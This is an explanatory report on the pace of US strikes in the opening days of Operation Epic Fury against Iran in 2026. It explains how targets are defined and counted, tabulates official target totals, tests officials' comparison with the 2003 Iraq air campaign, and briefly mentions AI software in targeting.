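# Strike tempo in the opening days of Operation Epic Fury and the role of AI

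## What was Operation Epic Fury, and how does a target come to be struck?

Operation Epic Fury was an American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, at the same time as a parallel Israeli campaign. US officials reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They described that day as larger than the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and said that artificial intelligence (AI) tools were doing the first sorting of incoming intelligence. Strike tempo, the number of targets a force hits per unit of time, became a common measure of the campaign's opening, and AI became a common explanation for it. Assessing either requires knowing what the American military means by a target and how much of the work of choosing one happens before the shooting starts.

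### The operation and the people who ran it

President Donald Trump's order to attack reached US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, at 3:38 p.m. Eastern time on 27 February: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." The first strikes came at 1:15 the next morning, 9:45 a.m. in Tehran. General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, gave this chronology at a Pentagon briefing on 2 March. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, published the transcript as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. According to Caine, cyber and space units went first, to blind Iranian sensors and disrupt communications. More than 100 aircraft followed in a single wave, while ships fired Tomahawk cruise missiles and ground units fired precision weapons.

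Officials described the operation's aims differently. On the first day, Centcom's *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026) gave the purpose as dismantling "the Iranian regime's security apparatus", beginning with sites that posed an imminent threat. It listed command posts of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, air defences, missile and drone launch sites, and military airfields. Two days later Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave a narrower list: destroy Iran's offensive missiles, its missile production, its navy and "other security infrastructure", and ensure that it never has nuclear weapons. He denied that this was a "regime-change war", and added that the regime had changed anyway. Caine spoke of preventing Iran from projecting power outside its borders. These differences affect any count of targets, because each aim implies its own set, and a "security apparatus" includes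 far more buildings than a missile force does.

Israel fought its own campaign alongside the American one. An Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Caine linked the unusual daylight start to an Israeli "trigger event" that he did not describe. The two forces coordinated closely, but Caine reported Israel's effort separately, as hundreds of sorties against hundreds of targets.

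Four Americans made many of the public statements about the campaign's pace. Admiral Brad Cooper commands Centcom from Tampa, Florida. He took over in August 2025 after serving as deputy commander, and his area covers 21 countries from Israel to Pakistan, according to The Maritime Executive's *Navy Officer Takes the Helm at Central Command* (2025). Navy Captain Tim Hawkins is his spokesman. Hegseth is the civilian head of the department. Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advises the president but does not command the forces. Trump's order went through Hegseth to Cooper.

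Hegseth opened the 2 March briefing by saying that he and Caine had just finished an update with Cooper. So when several of these officials give the same figure, they are probably repeating it from one headquarters, and their agreement adds little evidence that it is correct.

### What counts as one target

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for choosing and attacking targets, defines a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary" and that commanders are considering for attack or some other action. It may be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation, or something virtual such as a computer network. A thing becomes a target when planners start considering it, which may be years before anyone fires at it, if anyone ever does.

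The definition of a target does not specify its size. The glossary in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Vocabulary Q-Z* includes anything from an area or a whole installation down to equipment. NATO's targeting manual, *AJP-3.9*, records an American reservation that the United States defines a target less broadly than NATO does.

The Joint Chiefs sort an enemy's assets into levels. A target system, such as air defence, has components, the components contain targets, and the targets have elements. In their example, airfields are among the components of an air defence system, and an airfield is broken down into runways, fuel, munitions, maintenance areas, operations areas and personnel. An official can therefore count at several levels, and Caine did not say which one he used for his total of more than 1,000.

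Four other units turn up in official statements:

- An **aim point** is the exact spot that a weapon is meant to hit. For precision weapons, analysts measure it in three dimensions and give it its own code. One target may have several.
- A **munition** is a single bomb, missile or attack drone.
- A **sortie** is one flight by one aircraft. A Tomahawk that leaves a ship involves no sortie at all, so a count of sorties misses part of the first day.
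- A **strike** is the loosest of the lot. It usually means one attack, on however many targets.

An airbase might have two runways, eight aircraft shelters, three fuel tanks, two munitions bunkers, a radar, a control tower, a maintenance hangar, a command post and a barracks. It would count as one target on a list of installations and 20 on a list of structures. If planners want three craters in each runway and one hit on every other structure, they need 24 aim points. If they assign a second bomb to each shelter to be surer of destroying it, they need 32 munitions, which aircraft carrying four bombs each would deliver in eight sorties. An official could honestly report this attack as 1, 8, 20, 24 or 32, depending on whether the count is of installations, sorties, structures, aim points or munitions.

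Centcom's smaller operations show how much counts of strikes, targets and munitions can differ. In Syria, between 3 and 12 February 2026, its forces made 10 strikes against more than 30 Islamic State targets, according to a release on DVIDS, the American military's media service. In an earlier attack there, on 19 December 2025, American and Jordanian forces hit more than 70 targets with more than 100 munitions, Centcom reported. That is about three targets per strike in the first case and roughly one and a half munitions per target in the second. Neither ratio can be applied to another campaign. In his briefing on Iran, Caine cited "hundreds of missions", "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance and more than 1,000 targets, but the target figure covered the first 24 hours, while the other two covered two days.

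A target can be hit without being destroyed. The military checks what a weapon did in a separate step called battle damage assessment. Caine told reporters that Cooper's staff was still doing this assessment, and that it would take longer than after a single raid because the attacks were continuing.

### From a commander's request to an attack order

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists six stages between a commander's first request and the order that sends aircraft out. The list comes from Shashank Joshi of The Economist. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines and war on an industrial scale* explains how the stages work at Centcom.

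Targeting begins when a commander asks what the force could attack in a given scenario. For Iran, the scenarios might range from bombing nuclear sites to toppling the regime.

The intelligence directorate, known as J2, then builds a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. Much of this exists before any crisis, because regional commands keep target databases for their standing war plans. Under the Joint Chiefs' procedure, each candidate gets an electronic folder, which analysts fill in from a basic identification up to enough detail to carry out an attack. Before a candidate can join the list of approved targets, a board has to validate it by checking that hitting it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A commander can also ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target,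 which means checking that it is what the folder describes. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and take attention from the riskiest cases.

The same database holds the no-strike list of schools, hospitals, religious sites, embassies and other places that international law or the rules of engagement protect. Entries on it are not targets, and staff are supposed to update it continuously. A separate restricted list covers valid targets that can be struck only under certain conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

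The third step is matching weapons to targets. A specialist called a weaponeer works out which munition, and how many, will have the desired effect, such as a bunker-buster for a buried site or a satellite-guided bomb for an ordinary building. Software has long helped with this by estimating the chance of destroying the target and the likely harm to civilians. It can also map the predicted footprint of blast and fragments as a jagged shape that planners call a "splat".

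Next a lawyer reviews the targets. A former American commander told The Economist that the lawyer sets out the consequences of a strike but does not forbid it, and that "the ultimate lawyer is the commander".

The strategy and plans directorate, J5, assembles all this into a war plan. The operations directorate, J3, then breaks the plan down into air tasking orders, which tell units what to attack and when. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, an order normally covers 24 hours of flying and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Staffs therefore work on about five at any time: one in execution, three at different points of preparation, and at least one finished order whose results they are still assessing. The supply of aircraft and weapons also limits how many targets the force can strike in a day, however many are approved. When the list of approved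 targets exceeds that limit, planners draw a "cut line" at the point where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out.

The process is less orderly than Joshi's list of six stages suggests. The Joint Chiefs describe a cycle whose phases overlap and which ends with assessment, a stage Joshi leaves out. The staff uses what it learns from one day's attacks to decide which targets go back on the list to be struck again.

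Much of this work now involves software. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources. According to Defense One, it also generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage. The US military reportedly used it against Iran, though Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear exactly how.

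### Planned targets and targets that turn up

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which planners know about a target early enough to put it into a plan or an air tasking order. Some of these targets have a scheduled time. Others are on call, meaning that the attack is ready but won't begin until a certain event occurs. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a building that analysts watch and that becomes a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives.

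Dynamic targeting handles targets that the day's order did not foresee, such as a truck-mounted missile launcher that leaves its hiding place at noon. First, a sensor has to find it, which means only detecting something that may be worth a closer look. Other sensors fix it, confirming what it is and exactly where, and track it if it moves. In the "target" step, staff check the launcher against the no-strike and restricted lists, apply the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Then a crew engages the launcher, and someone assesses the result. The U.S. Air Force notes that the "target" step can be the longest of the six, because it fits into a short time the checks that a planned target goes through over days, and that the whole sequence may have to finish within minutes. The Joint Chiefs hold planned and dynamic targeting to the same general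 standard of intelligence work, but they accept that analysts may know a dynamic target in less detail before the attack.

Whether a target is deliberate or dynamic depends on when the staff learns of it. The U.S. Air Force says it is a mistake to equate deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile. Planners can schedule an attack on a mobile launcher if they learn its position in time, and an office block that was of no interest in the morning can become a dynamic target by the afternoon.

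A force can hit a great many planned targets in a day if it has the aircraft and missiles, because nearly all the analysis is done before the operation starts. Dynamic targets have to be analysed during the operation, so the speed of the staff and its software limits the pace much more. Caine called the opening the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, and said that strike packages and long-range weapons had neutralised "hundreds of pre-planned targets". At the same briefing, Hegseth described pushing into Iranian airspace to destroy anything that moved to shoot at American forces, which is largely dynamic work. Neither man said how many of the first day's targets were planned and how many were dynamic.

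## How many targets did US forces hit in the opening days?

By Centcom's count, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by the morning of the fifth day. They therefore hit about half of those targets on the first day. No independent count appears to exist.

Centcom released most of its totals in short fact sheets and posts on X, which news outlets then reported. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) gives the 24-hour total, and Naval Today's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) gives the 48-hour total. The 72-hour total is from Phillips's *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (2026). Cooper gave a figure in a video on 3 March, which Israel National News reported. Caine gave another at a briefing the next morning, 103 hours into the campaign, according to the Department of War transcript.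 The first-week total is from Bernama's *US CENTCOM* (2026), and the ten-day total is from Rudaw. The last two totals in the table are from the 12 March and 6 April editions of Centcom's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

| Point in the campaign | Official total | Added | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (1 March) | over 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1,000 | Centcom, in Defense One |
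| 48 hours (2 March) | over 1,250 | about 250 | 250 | Centcom, in Naval Today |
| 72 hours (3 March) | over 1,700 | about 450 | 450 | Centcom, in Phillips |
| Under 100 hours (3 March) | nearly 2,000 | just under 300 | – | Cooper, in Israel National News |
| About 103 hours (4 March) | over 2,000 | about 300 since hour 72 | 230 | Caine, in Department of War transcript |
| 7 days (6 March) | over 3,000 | about 1,000 | 370 | Centcom, in Bernama |
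| 10 days (9 March) | over 5,000 | about 2,000 | 670 | Centcom, in Rudaw |
| 13 days (12 March) | about 6,000 | about 1,000 | 330 | Centcom |
| 38 days (6 April) | over 13,000 | about 7,000 | 280 | Centcom |

### How the pace changed

A thousand targets in a day averages about 42 an hour, although the hits came in waves. On the second day the rate fell to about 10 an hour, a quarter of the first day's. It rose to about 19 an hour on the third day, then dropped to about 10 over the 31 hours before Caine's briefing. After the first day, the rate was highest between the seventh and tenth days, at about 28 an hour.

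*Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes much the same curve. The pace eases after the first day, which the analysts attribute to conserving scarce long-range missiles, then picks up between days 7 and 10 and settles at 300 to 500 targets a day. Centcom's totals point to the bottom of that range. It reported over 12,300 targets on 1 April, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026). If the ten-day figure of "over 5,000" means anything from 5,000 to 5,999, US forces averaged between about 275 and 320 targets a day over the 23 days between the two counts.

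All these increases are approximate because "over 1,000" is only a minimum. If Centcom rounded its early totals down to the nearest 50, the gain could be anywhere from about 200 to 300 on the second day and from about 400 to 500 on the third. Any combination of those values still shows a fall on day two and a partial recovery on day three. The later peak is less certain. With totals rounded down to the nearest thousand, the gain between the seventh and tenth days could be anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000.

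The Jerusalem Post (2026) gave slightly different running totals of 900, 1,200 and 1,700 targets for the first three days. By those totals, US forces hit 900 targets on the first day, 300 on the second and 500 on the third, so the second day's count was still a third of the first's. The newspaper did not explain why its first two figures were lower than Centcom's.

US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first week, according to Centcom, so the phrase "2,000 targets within a week" is true but misleading. Cooper put the count at nearly 2,000 on the evening of the fourth day, and Caine put it above 2,000 early on the fifth. There is no official total for the sixth day, but CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* interpolates a figure of more than 2,500.

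Officials often said the pace was rising when the totals did not show it. "We are accelerating, not decelerating," Hegseth told reporters on 4 March, and Caine added that "the throttle is coming up". US forces were then hitting about 230 targets a day, half as many as on the third day. The increase they promised came within the week.

On 10 March an official made a similar promise, telling a press conference that the day would be "yet again, our most intense day", according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. This is harder to reconcile with Centcom's count, which rose by only about 1,000 targets between 9 and 12 March. If US forces had hit more targets on 10 March than on 28 February, that day would have accounted for all or nearly all of the increase. The official may have meant flights or bombs rather than targets.

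Centcom later published flight counts. On 17 March it reported over 7,000 targets and over 6,500 combat flights, according to Kurdistan24's *U.S. Central Command Reports Major Strikes in Operation Epic Fury Against Iran*. Centcom put both figures above 11,000 by 28 March, and on 1 April it reported 12,300 targets and 13,000 flights. These figures work out to roughly one target per flight, though Centcom did not say whether a "combat flight" includes tankers and radar planes. The 12 March fact sheet has no flight total, so outsiders cannot calculate this ratio for the opening days, when ships and ground launchers were also firing many of the weapons.

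On 5 March Cooper said that heavy bombers had struck close to 200 targets in the previous 72 hours, Joint Base San Antonio reported. Centcom's totals imply roughly 1,000 targets for the same three days, so the bombers' share would be about a fifth.

### What Centcom counts as struck

These totals count targets struck, not targets destroyed. Centcom blurred the difference on 24 March, when it wrote on X that its forces had "destroyed more than 9,000 military targets". The Dallas Express (2026) printed that post alongside an announcement that described the same 9,000 targets as struck.

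Finding out how many targets were destroyed takes sensors, but Caine said on 4 March that much of the force's intelligence and surveillance capability was being used to hunt missile launchers and attack drones. Five weeks later, according to DefenseScoop (2026), officials were still referring to damage assessments to come. A former senior defence official told the outlet that the numbers published by then seemed reasonable but left out what Iran still had hidden, including "probably thousands" of drones in the mountains alone. The target totals also leave out what remained, so a count of 2,000 could represent 80% of Iran's sites if it had 2,500, or 10% if it had 20,000.

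The count also gives every target the same weight. Cooper's total of nearly 2,000 came with a report of 17 destroyed ships, including a submarine, and each ship presumably adds one to the total, as a radar does. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* lists individual missile batteries, radar arrays, bunkers and launchers among the targets, not only whole installations. If so, Centcom's unit is closer to a single structure or weapon than to a base. Israel National News quoted Cooper as saying on 25 March that his forces had hit "the 10,000th Iranian target just hours ago". His remark suggests that his staff keeps a running count of such items.

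By 12 March Centcom had also added missile and drone factories, other weapons plants, and warehouses for naval mines to the types of target it listed on the first day. Cooper had explained part of this change a week earlier, when he said that the president had given Centcom a further task, to "raze or level" Iran's ballistic missile industry, as Breaking Defense's *3,000 strikes, 43 ships hit* (2026) reported. The totals combine all these types, so they may count a workshop in a factory complex hit in the second week the same way as an air defence radar hit on the first morning.

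Centcom also did not define its terms. Its fact sheets do not make clear whether a bunker bombed on Saturday and again on Tuesday counts once or twice. Any double counting would be small on the first day, when there had been little time to hit the same target again, but could be larger by April.

In earlier American campaigns in the Middle East, the Pentagon published daily strike updates or regular statistical summaries, according to CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*, but for Iran it gave only approximate totals and lists of the equipment involved. The Jerusalem Post similarly complained that the American updates repeated the same generic categories each day while the Israeli ones were specific. Without a list of sites, outsiders cannot use satellite photographs to check Centcom's targets one by one.

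### Two thousand munitions, or tens of thousands

In his video of 3 March, Cooper said US forces had hit nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions. That is about one munition per target, a ratio that offers one way to test the target count.

The day before, about 57 hours into the campaign, Caine had put the amount of ordnance used in the "tens of thousands", according to the Department of War transcript. That means at least 20,000, which is at least ten times Cooper's figure and covers a shorter period. Centcom's totals imply about 1,400 targets by then, so Caine's figure would mean at least 14 pieces of ordnance per target.

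Past campaigns fit Cooper's version far better. CSIS found that American forces used about 1.5 munitions per target in the first month of the 2003 Iraq war, when 68 per cent of the munitions were guided. In Libya in 2011, where the coalition used only guided weapons, the ratio was still 1.3 because some weapons miss or fail. CSIS applied the Libyan ratio to 2,000 targets and estimated that about 2,600 munitions were used in the first 100 hours, which is just about consistent with "more than 2,000". CSIS took the number of targets from Cooper, so its estimate does not confirm that number.

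The closest thing to an outside check is a ledger kept by the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines, which combines open-source tracking of attacks with expert judgement. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) reports that the ledger shows about 5,197 munitions fired in the first four days. That total covers the United States, Israel and their partners, and includes interceptors fired at incoming missiles, among them 943 Patriots, so American weapons aimed at targets in Iran can only be a fraction of it. A later commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, extended the ledger to 16 days and reached 11,294, which means the whole coalition fired fewer than 20,000 munitions in more than two weeks, even with interceptors included.

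The ledger, by contrast, probably undercounts the munitions fired. An early version, reported by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, listed just over 900 American offensive munitions in the first 36 hours, including 210 satellite-guided JDAM bombs, 120 Tomahawks, 90 anti-radar missiles and 70 air-launched JASSM cruise missiles. That is fewer weapons than the number of targets Centcom counted in the first 24 hours. Either many weapons hit more than one target each, Centcom's total is too high, or the researchers missed some of the weapons fired. The last explanation seems most likely because the tally depends on what becomes public within days, but it can't be confirmed from the ledger alone.

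Other outside estimates also disagree, though by much less than a factor of ten. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimated 375 Tomahawks in the first 96 hours, while CSIS estimated 319 over the first six days. *The American Military's Center of Gravity* (Burger, 2026), a study for the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, gives low, middle and high estimates for each weapon. Its high estimate for Tomahawks is about 2.4 times its low one. Burger was still using such ranges at the end of July, five months after the first strikes.

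Caine's phrase therefore cannot be a count of bombs and missiles fired at Iranian targets, unless nearly every other figure is badly wrong. He may have included cannon shells, small rockets and other items that Cooper left out, or he may have misspoken. No public source appears to reconcile the two statements. On 4 March, Caine said he did not want to talk about munitions quantities because they were "an operational security matter".

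If Cooper's ratio is roughly right, it also supports the view that Centcom counts small individual targets rather than whole bases, which would have averaged many munitions each. Some targets did take more than one weapon. On 5 March, according to Breaking Defense, Cooper described two bombers dropping dozens of 2,000-pound penetrating bombs on buried missile launchers. For the average to stay near one, a large majority of the other targets must have received a single weapon each. About 1,000 to 1,500 weapons would then have hit the first day's 1,000 targets, which would have been spread over a much smaller number of separate places.

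### Israel's first day

Caine left Israel's targets out of his figure, and CSIS also treats the US and Israeli counts as separate totals to be added. Some news reports, however, included Israel's attacks in the American number. NTD's *US Strikes More Than 1,000 Targets in Iran on First Day* (2026), for instance, attributed the 1,000 to US and Israeli forces together, although its headline mentions only the US.

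The Israeli military announced on 28 February that about 200 fighter jets had dropped hundreds of munitions on approximately 500 targets, mainly air defences and missile launchers, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Israel Defence Forces report largest ever air assault* (2026). CSIS puts the Israeli total for the first 24 hours at over 750. The two figures are probably compatible, because the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, attributed the 500 to a single mass sortie that afternoon. It issued its *Daily Report* (2026) on the evening of 28 February, with most of the night still to come.

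Adding CSIS's figure to Centcom's gives more than 1,750 targets for the first day, of which American forces hit a little under 60 per cent. Israel later accounted for the larger share. By the fourteenth day, Pentagon officials were reporting that the two countries had hit over 15,000 targets together. Centcom's own total was about 6,000 the day before, which leaves roughly 9,000 for Israel.

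## Was the first day really twice the scale of Iraq in 2003?

The first day was twice the scale of Iraq in 2003 only if Israel's attacks are included. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces together hit at least one and a half times as many points, and used about twice as many weapons, as the American-led coalition did on the opening day of its main air campaign against Iraq. US forces alone roughly matched the 2003 figures for targets and weapons but almost certainly flew fewer sorties.

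### What Cooper and Hegseth said

Cooper made the comparison in his video of 3 March. In the transcript on Dailymotion, he recalls the "shock and awe strikes of 2003" and says, "The first 24 hours of this operation were nearly double the scale." Some reports have him saying "literally double". That is probably a mishearing, because The Times of Israel's *US says it has bombed over 2,000 targets in Iran*, The Economist's *The Iran war has been a stunning operational success* and Israel National News all quote "nearly double".

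Cooper did not say what he was measuring. Others supplied a measure themselves. For example, Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), an analysis by a group that monitors civilian harm, gives the claim as double the "fire power". He was also unclear about whose first 24 hours he meant. "This operation" would normally mean the American campaign alone, but in the sentence just before the comparison, he credited the opening strikes to his own forces "together with Israel". The aviation news site FlightGlobal took him to mean the joint attack.

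The next morning, Hegseth told reporters that Epic Fury had so far "delivered twice the air power of shock and awe of Iraq in 2003", according to the Department of War transcript. The White House repeated the line the same day in *America's Warriors Are Obliterating Iranian Terror Regime with Unrelenting Force* (2026). Hegseth may have been passing on Cooper's comparison, since Caine cited the video at the same briefing. Taken literally, though, his claim differs from Cooper's. It covers four days instead of one, it names only the American operation, and "air power" could mean aircraft, flights, bombs or targets.

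### What happened on 21 March 2003

"Shock and awe" began as a theory in a 1996 study by Harlan Ullman and James Wade, which proposed an attack so sudden and massive that it would paralyse an enemy's will to fight. Journalists later used the phrase for the televised bombing of Baghdad on the night of 21 March 2003 (*What Happened to Shock and Awe?*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003). Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign, said he had never used the term.

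By that night the war was nearly two days old. According to the Air Force Association's *Gulf War II* (2003), it had opened before dawn on 20 March, Baghdad time, when two F-117 stealth aircraft dropped four bombs on a compound where the CIA believed Saddam Hussein was staying, and ships fired about 40 Tomahawks. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *19 Mar 2003* reports that the missiles had three targets. Cooper's reference to shock and awe shows that he meant the much larger attack, not this opening strike, beside which almost any later campaign would look enormous.

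The larger attack began at 9 p.m. Baghdad time on 21 March. Moseley's staff compiled the most complete official statistics on the war in the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom: By the Numbers* (2003). The report lists over 1,700 sorties for the attack, but that total includes 504 cruise missiles. Aircraft flew the other 1,200 or so.

Other counts come from Major General Stanley McChrystal's Pentagon briefing, printed in Scoop's *DoD News Briefing 22 March*, the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003), and the running chronology in CSIS analyst Anthony Cordesman's *The Iraq War* (2003).

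| Source | All sorties | Strike sorties | Cruise missiles | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McChrystal, in Scoop | over 1,000 | – | over 500 | several hundred |
| U.S. Air Force, 22 March | nearly 2,000 | nearly 1,000 | hundreds | – |
| Cordesman, 14 April | 1,500 | 700 | 600 | about 1,000 aim points |
| U.S. Air Force, 30 April | over 1,700, including missiles | – | 504 | – |
| Air Force Association, September | – | over 700 | over 500 | several hundred planned |

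The figures differ partly because of timing. McChrystal spoke the day after the attack began and was describing "yesterday", so his figures may cover less than 24 hours, while Cordesman's cover the full 24 hours from the first strikes. Strike sorties are the flights that carried out attacks, and the rest were flown by tankers, jammers, escorts, surveillance aircraft and other supporting aircraft.

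The Economist gives about 1,300 "offensive sorties" for the first day of serious fighting in both 1991 and 2003. That is well above every count of strike sorties for 21 March 2003. It equals Cordesman's 700 strike sorties plus his 600 cruise missiles, so The Economist's number may include missiles.

The last column matters most for Cooper's claim. McChrystal spoke of several hundred targets, while Cordesman wrote "About 1,000 targets, aka aim-points". Both can be right if the average target had two or three aim points. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special* (2003) gives a higher figure, about 1,400 aim points, but for preparatory attacks on 19 March. No other account describes attacks that large on that date. The magazine's description, which includes strategic targets in three major cities, fits the main attack on 21 March much better, so the date may be wrong. If so, the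 2003 baseline rises by 40 per cent.

The 2003 attack was also smaller than officials had predicted. Before the war, they told the New York Times to expect 3,000 guided bombs and missiles in the first 48 hours. After four days the coalition had dropped 2,000, according to Washington Times figures quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Planners had scrapped some targets in southern Iraq because ground troops had already taken the area.

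American and British aircraft had also been bombing Iraq before the war began. They had patrolled no-fly zones there for years, and between June 2002 and the start of the war they dropped 606 bombs on 391 targets, the Air Force Association reports. The strikes were meant to disrupt Iraq's military command and control system. Air defences and command posts were among Centcom's first targets in Iran, so comparing only the opening days leaves out some of the equivalent strikes in Iraq.

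### Testing the ratio

For US forces alone, the comparison most favourable to the claim of twice the scale is between Centcom's 1,000 targets and McChrystal's "several hundred". The ratio is exactly two if he meant 500.

The two officials probably used "target" for different things. Centcom seems to have counted single structures and weapons, at about one munition each, and Moseley's staff reported about three munitions for every two aim points over the whole Iraq war. Centcom's targets in 2026 therefore look much more like the aim points of 2003 than the targets of 2003. If we compare them with Cordesman's 1,000 aim points, the American ratio falls to about one.

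The first day can fairly be called "nearly double" the scale of 2003 once Israel's targets are included. Adding the Israeli figure from CSIS brings the joint total to more than 1,750 targets, at least 1.75 times the 2003 figure.

The Israeli figure is uncertain, however. On 2 March the Israeli military put its total since the start of the war at just over 600 targets, according to JNS's *Israeli Air Force jets drop 2,500 munitions on 600-plus Iranian targets* (2026), which is fewer than the 750 CSIS gives for the first day alone. If Israel hit only the 500 targets it announced on 28 February, the joint ratio is about 1.5. Israel may also count in larger units, since it dropped 2,500 munitions on some 600 targets, or about four each. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) noted that an unnamed American official told Fox News the two forces had made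 nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. Strikes and targets are different units, but the figure is roughly consistent with a joint total of 1,500 to 1,750 targets over a full day.

Counting munitions gives a similar result. McChrystal reported 700 precision-guided munitions besides the cruise missiles, for a total of 1,200 to 1,300 weapons, depending on the missile count used. Defence officials said at the time that the opening attack used only guided weapons, so this total should leave out few if any bombs. US forces probably used 1,000 to 1,500 munitions on their first day in Iran, or 0.8 to 1.25 times the 2003 total. Israel dropped more than 1,200, according to JNS's *Israeli jets dropped 1,200-plus munitions on first day of war* (2026). Together the two countries used between 1.7 and 2.25 times as many weapons as the coalition had in 2003.

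Sorties support Cooper's claim least. Neither he nor Caine gave a first-day total for American flights, but the size of the force limits how many there could have been. The coalition had 735 fighters and 51 bombers in 2003, according to a Human Rights Watch table based on Air Force statistics. Cooper had 200 fighters and an unstated number of bombers. To double even the lowest count for 2003, which was 700 strike sorties, each of his fighters would have had to fly about seven times in 24 hours. The coalition's fighters averaged slightly less than one sortie a day in 2003.

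Later American totals also cast doubt on a figure of 1,400 strike sorties for the first day. USI of India's *Joint Air Campaigns* cites a White House figure of over 10,200 sorties by 8 April, or about 260 a day. Centcom's flight count is higher, averaging about 400 a day, and neither office has explained the difference. The first day was surely busier than average, but 1,400 strike sorties would be several times either average.

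Israel announced on 1 March that it had flown more than 700 sorties. The Economist reported that the two allies together were thought to have flown more offensive sorties on 28 February than the roughly 1,300 of 2003, but it did not suggest that they had flown twice as many.

Cooper's comparison therefore holds for the joint attack, measured in munitions or in small targets. It would be weaker if the coalition attacked 1,400 aim points on 21 March 2003, because the ratio for the joint attack would then be at most about 1.25. The coalition reached its 2003 total without modern AI, so the size of Epic Fury's first day is not in itself evidence of what AI contributed.

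Hegseth's four-day claim is harder to defend. Cooper reported that American forces used just over 2,000 munitions in just under 100 hours. The coalition used 2,000 precision-guided munitions in the first four days of bombing in 2003, and by then it was also dropping some unguided bombs, so the ratio is about one. Israel had dropped more than 5,000 bombs by 4 March, according to Airwars, and including them raises the ratio to more than three. Hegseth's claim of double works if he was comparing four days of American attacks, on about 2,000 targets, with the 1,000 aim points of a single day in 2003.

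Hegseth may well have had target counts in mind. In the same remarks he said the campaign had "seven times the intensity" of Israel's 12-day war against Iran in June 2025. Israel declared 900 targets in that war, or 75 a day. When Hegseth spoke, US forces were averaging about 465 a day, six times as many. Including Israel's targets in the current campaign would have put the multiple well above seven.

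Over a whole month, though, the daily rate was higher in Iraq. Moseley's staff recorded nearly 20,000 aim points struck in 30 days, or about 660 a day, while US forces averaged about 340 targets a day over the first 38 days in Iran. Almost four-fifths of the Iraqi aim points were struck in close air support (attacks near friendly troops) or in "kill boxes", areas where pilots searched for enemy forces. Many of these strikes were needed because the coalition was invading on the ground. Without those two categories, the Iraqi average drops to about 145 a day, well below the US rate in Iran.

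### Other campaigns

On 6 March Airwars compared the Iran campaign with several others, using figures that militaries announced at the time. Militaries don't all count the same thing, so its analysts compared the number of targets where they could. Where a military had not published daily figures, they averaged over longer periods.

| Campaign | Targets announced | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
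| US and Israel in Iran, 2026 | about 4,000 in 100 hours, partly estimated | 1,000 |
| Israel in Lebanon, September 2024 | 1,600 in the first 24 hours | – |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 in 23 days | 478 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 in 12 days | 75 |
| US in Yemen, 2025 | over 1,000 in 52 days | just under 20 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | just over 3,000 in six months | about 17 |
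| US-led coalition in Iraq, 1991 | 150 at the opening | – |

Airwars concluded that the first days of the Iran campaign far outpaced those of any other recent American or Israeli campaign. It left the 2003 invasion of Iraq out of the ranking because so much of that war was fought on the ground.

Half of the Iran figure is an estimate. Airwars took the 500 targets that Israel announced after the first day and assumed that Israel kept hitting 500 a day. Israel's total of just over 600 by 2 March suggests a much slower second and third day. But its statement at 100 hours listed 750 targets in Tehran, at least 300 defence systems and "hundreds" of command targets, which comes to well over 1,000 if the categories do not overlap. A joint total nearer 3,000 than 4,000 is quite possible. That would still be far more than in Gaza, where the 23-day average implies about 1,900 targets in four days,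 although the first four days may have been faster than average.

The ranking also compares the combined strikes of two air forces with those of one. American forces alone hit about 2,000 targets in their first four days in Iran, which only roughly matched Israel's average pace in Gaza. That was still much faster than earlier American campaigns against armed groups. In Yemen in 2025, US forces took 52 days to hit about as many targets as they hit in Iran on the first day.

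The 1991 figure probably reflects a change in how targets are counted more than a change in pace. If The Economist is right that the coalition flew about 1,300 offensive sorties on the first day of that war, it flew almost nine for each of the 150 targets, so those targets must have been large sites or very heavily attacked ones.

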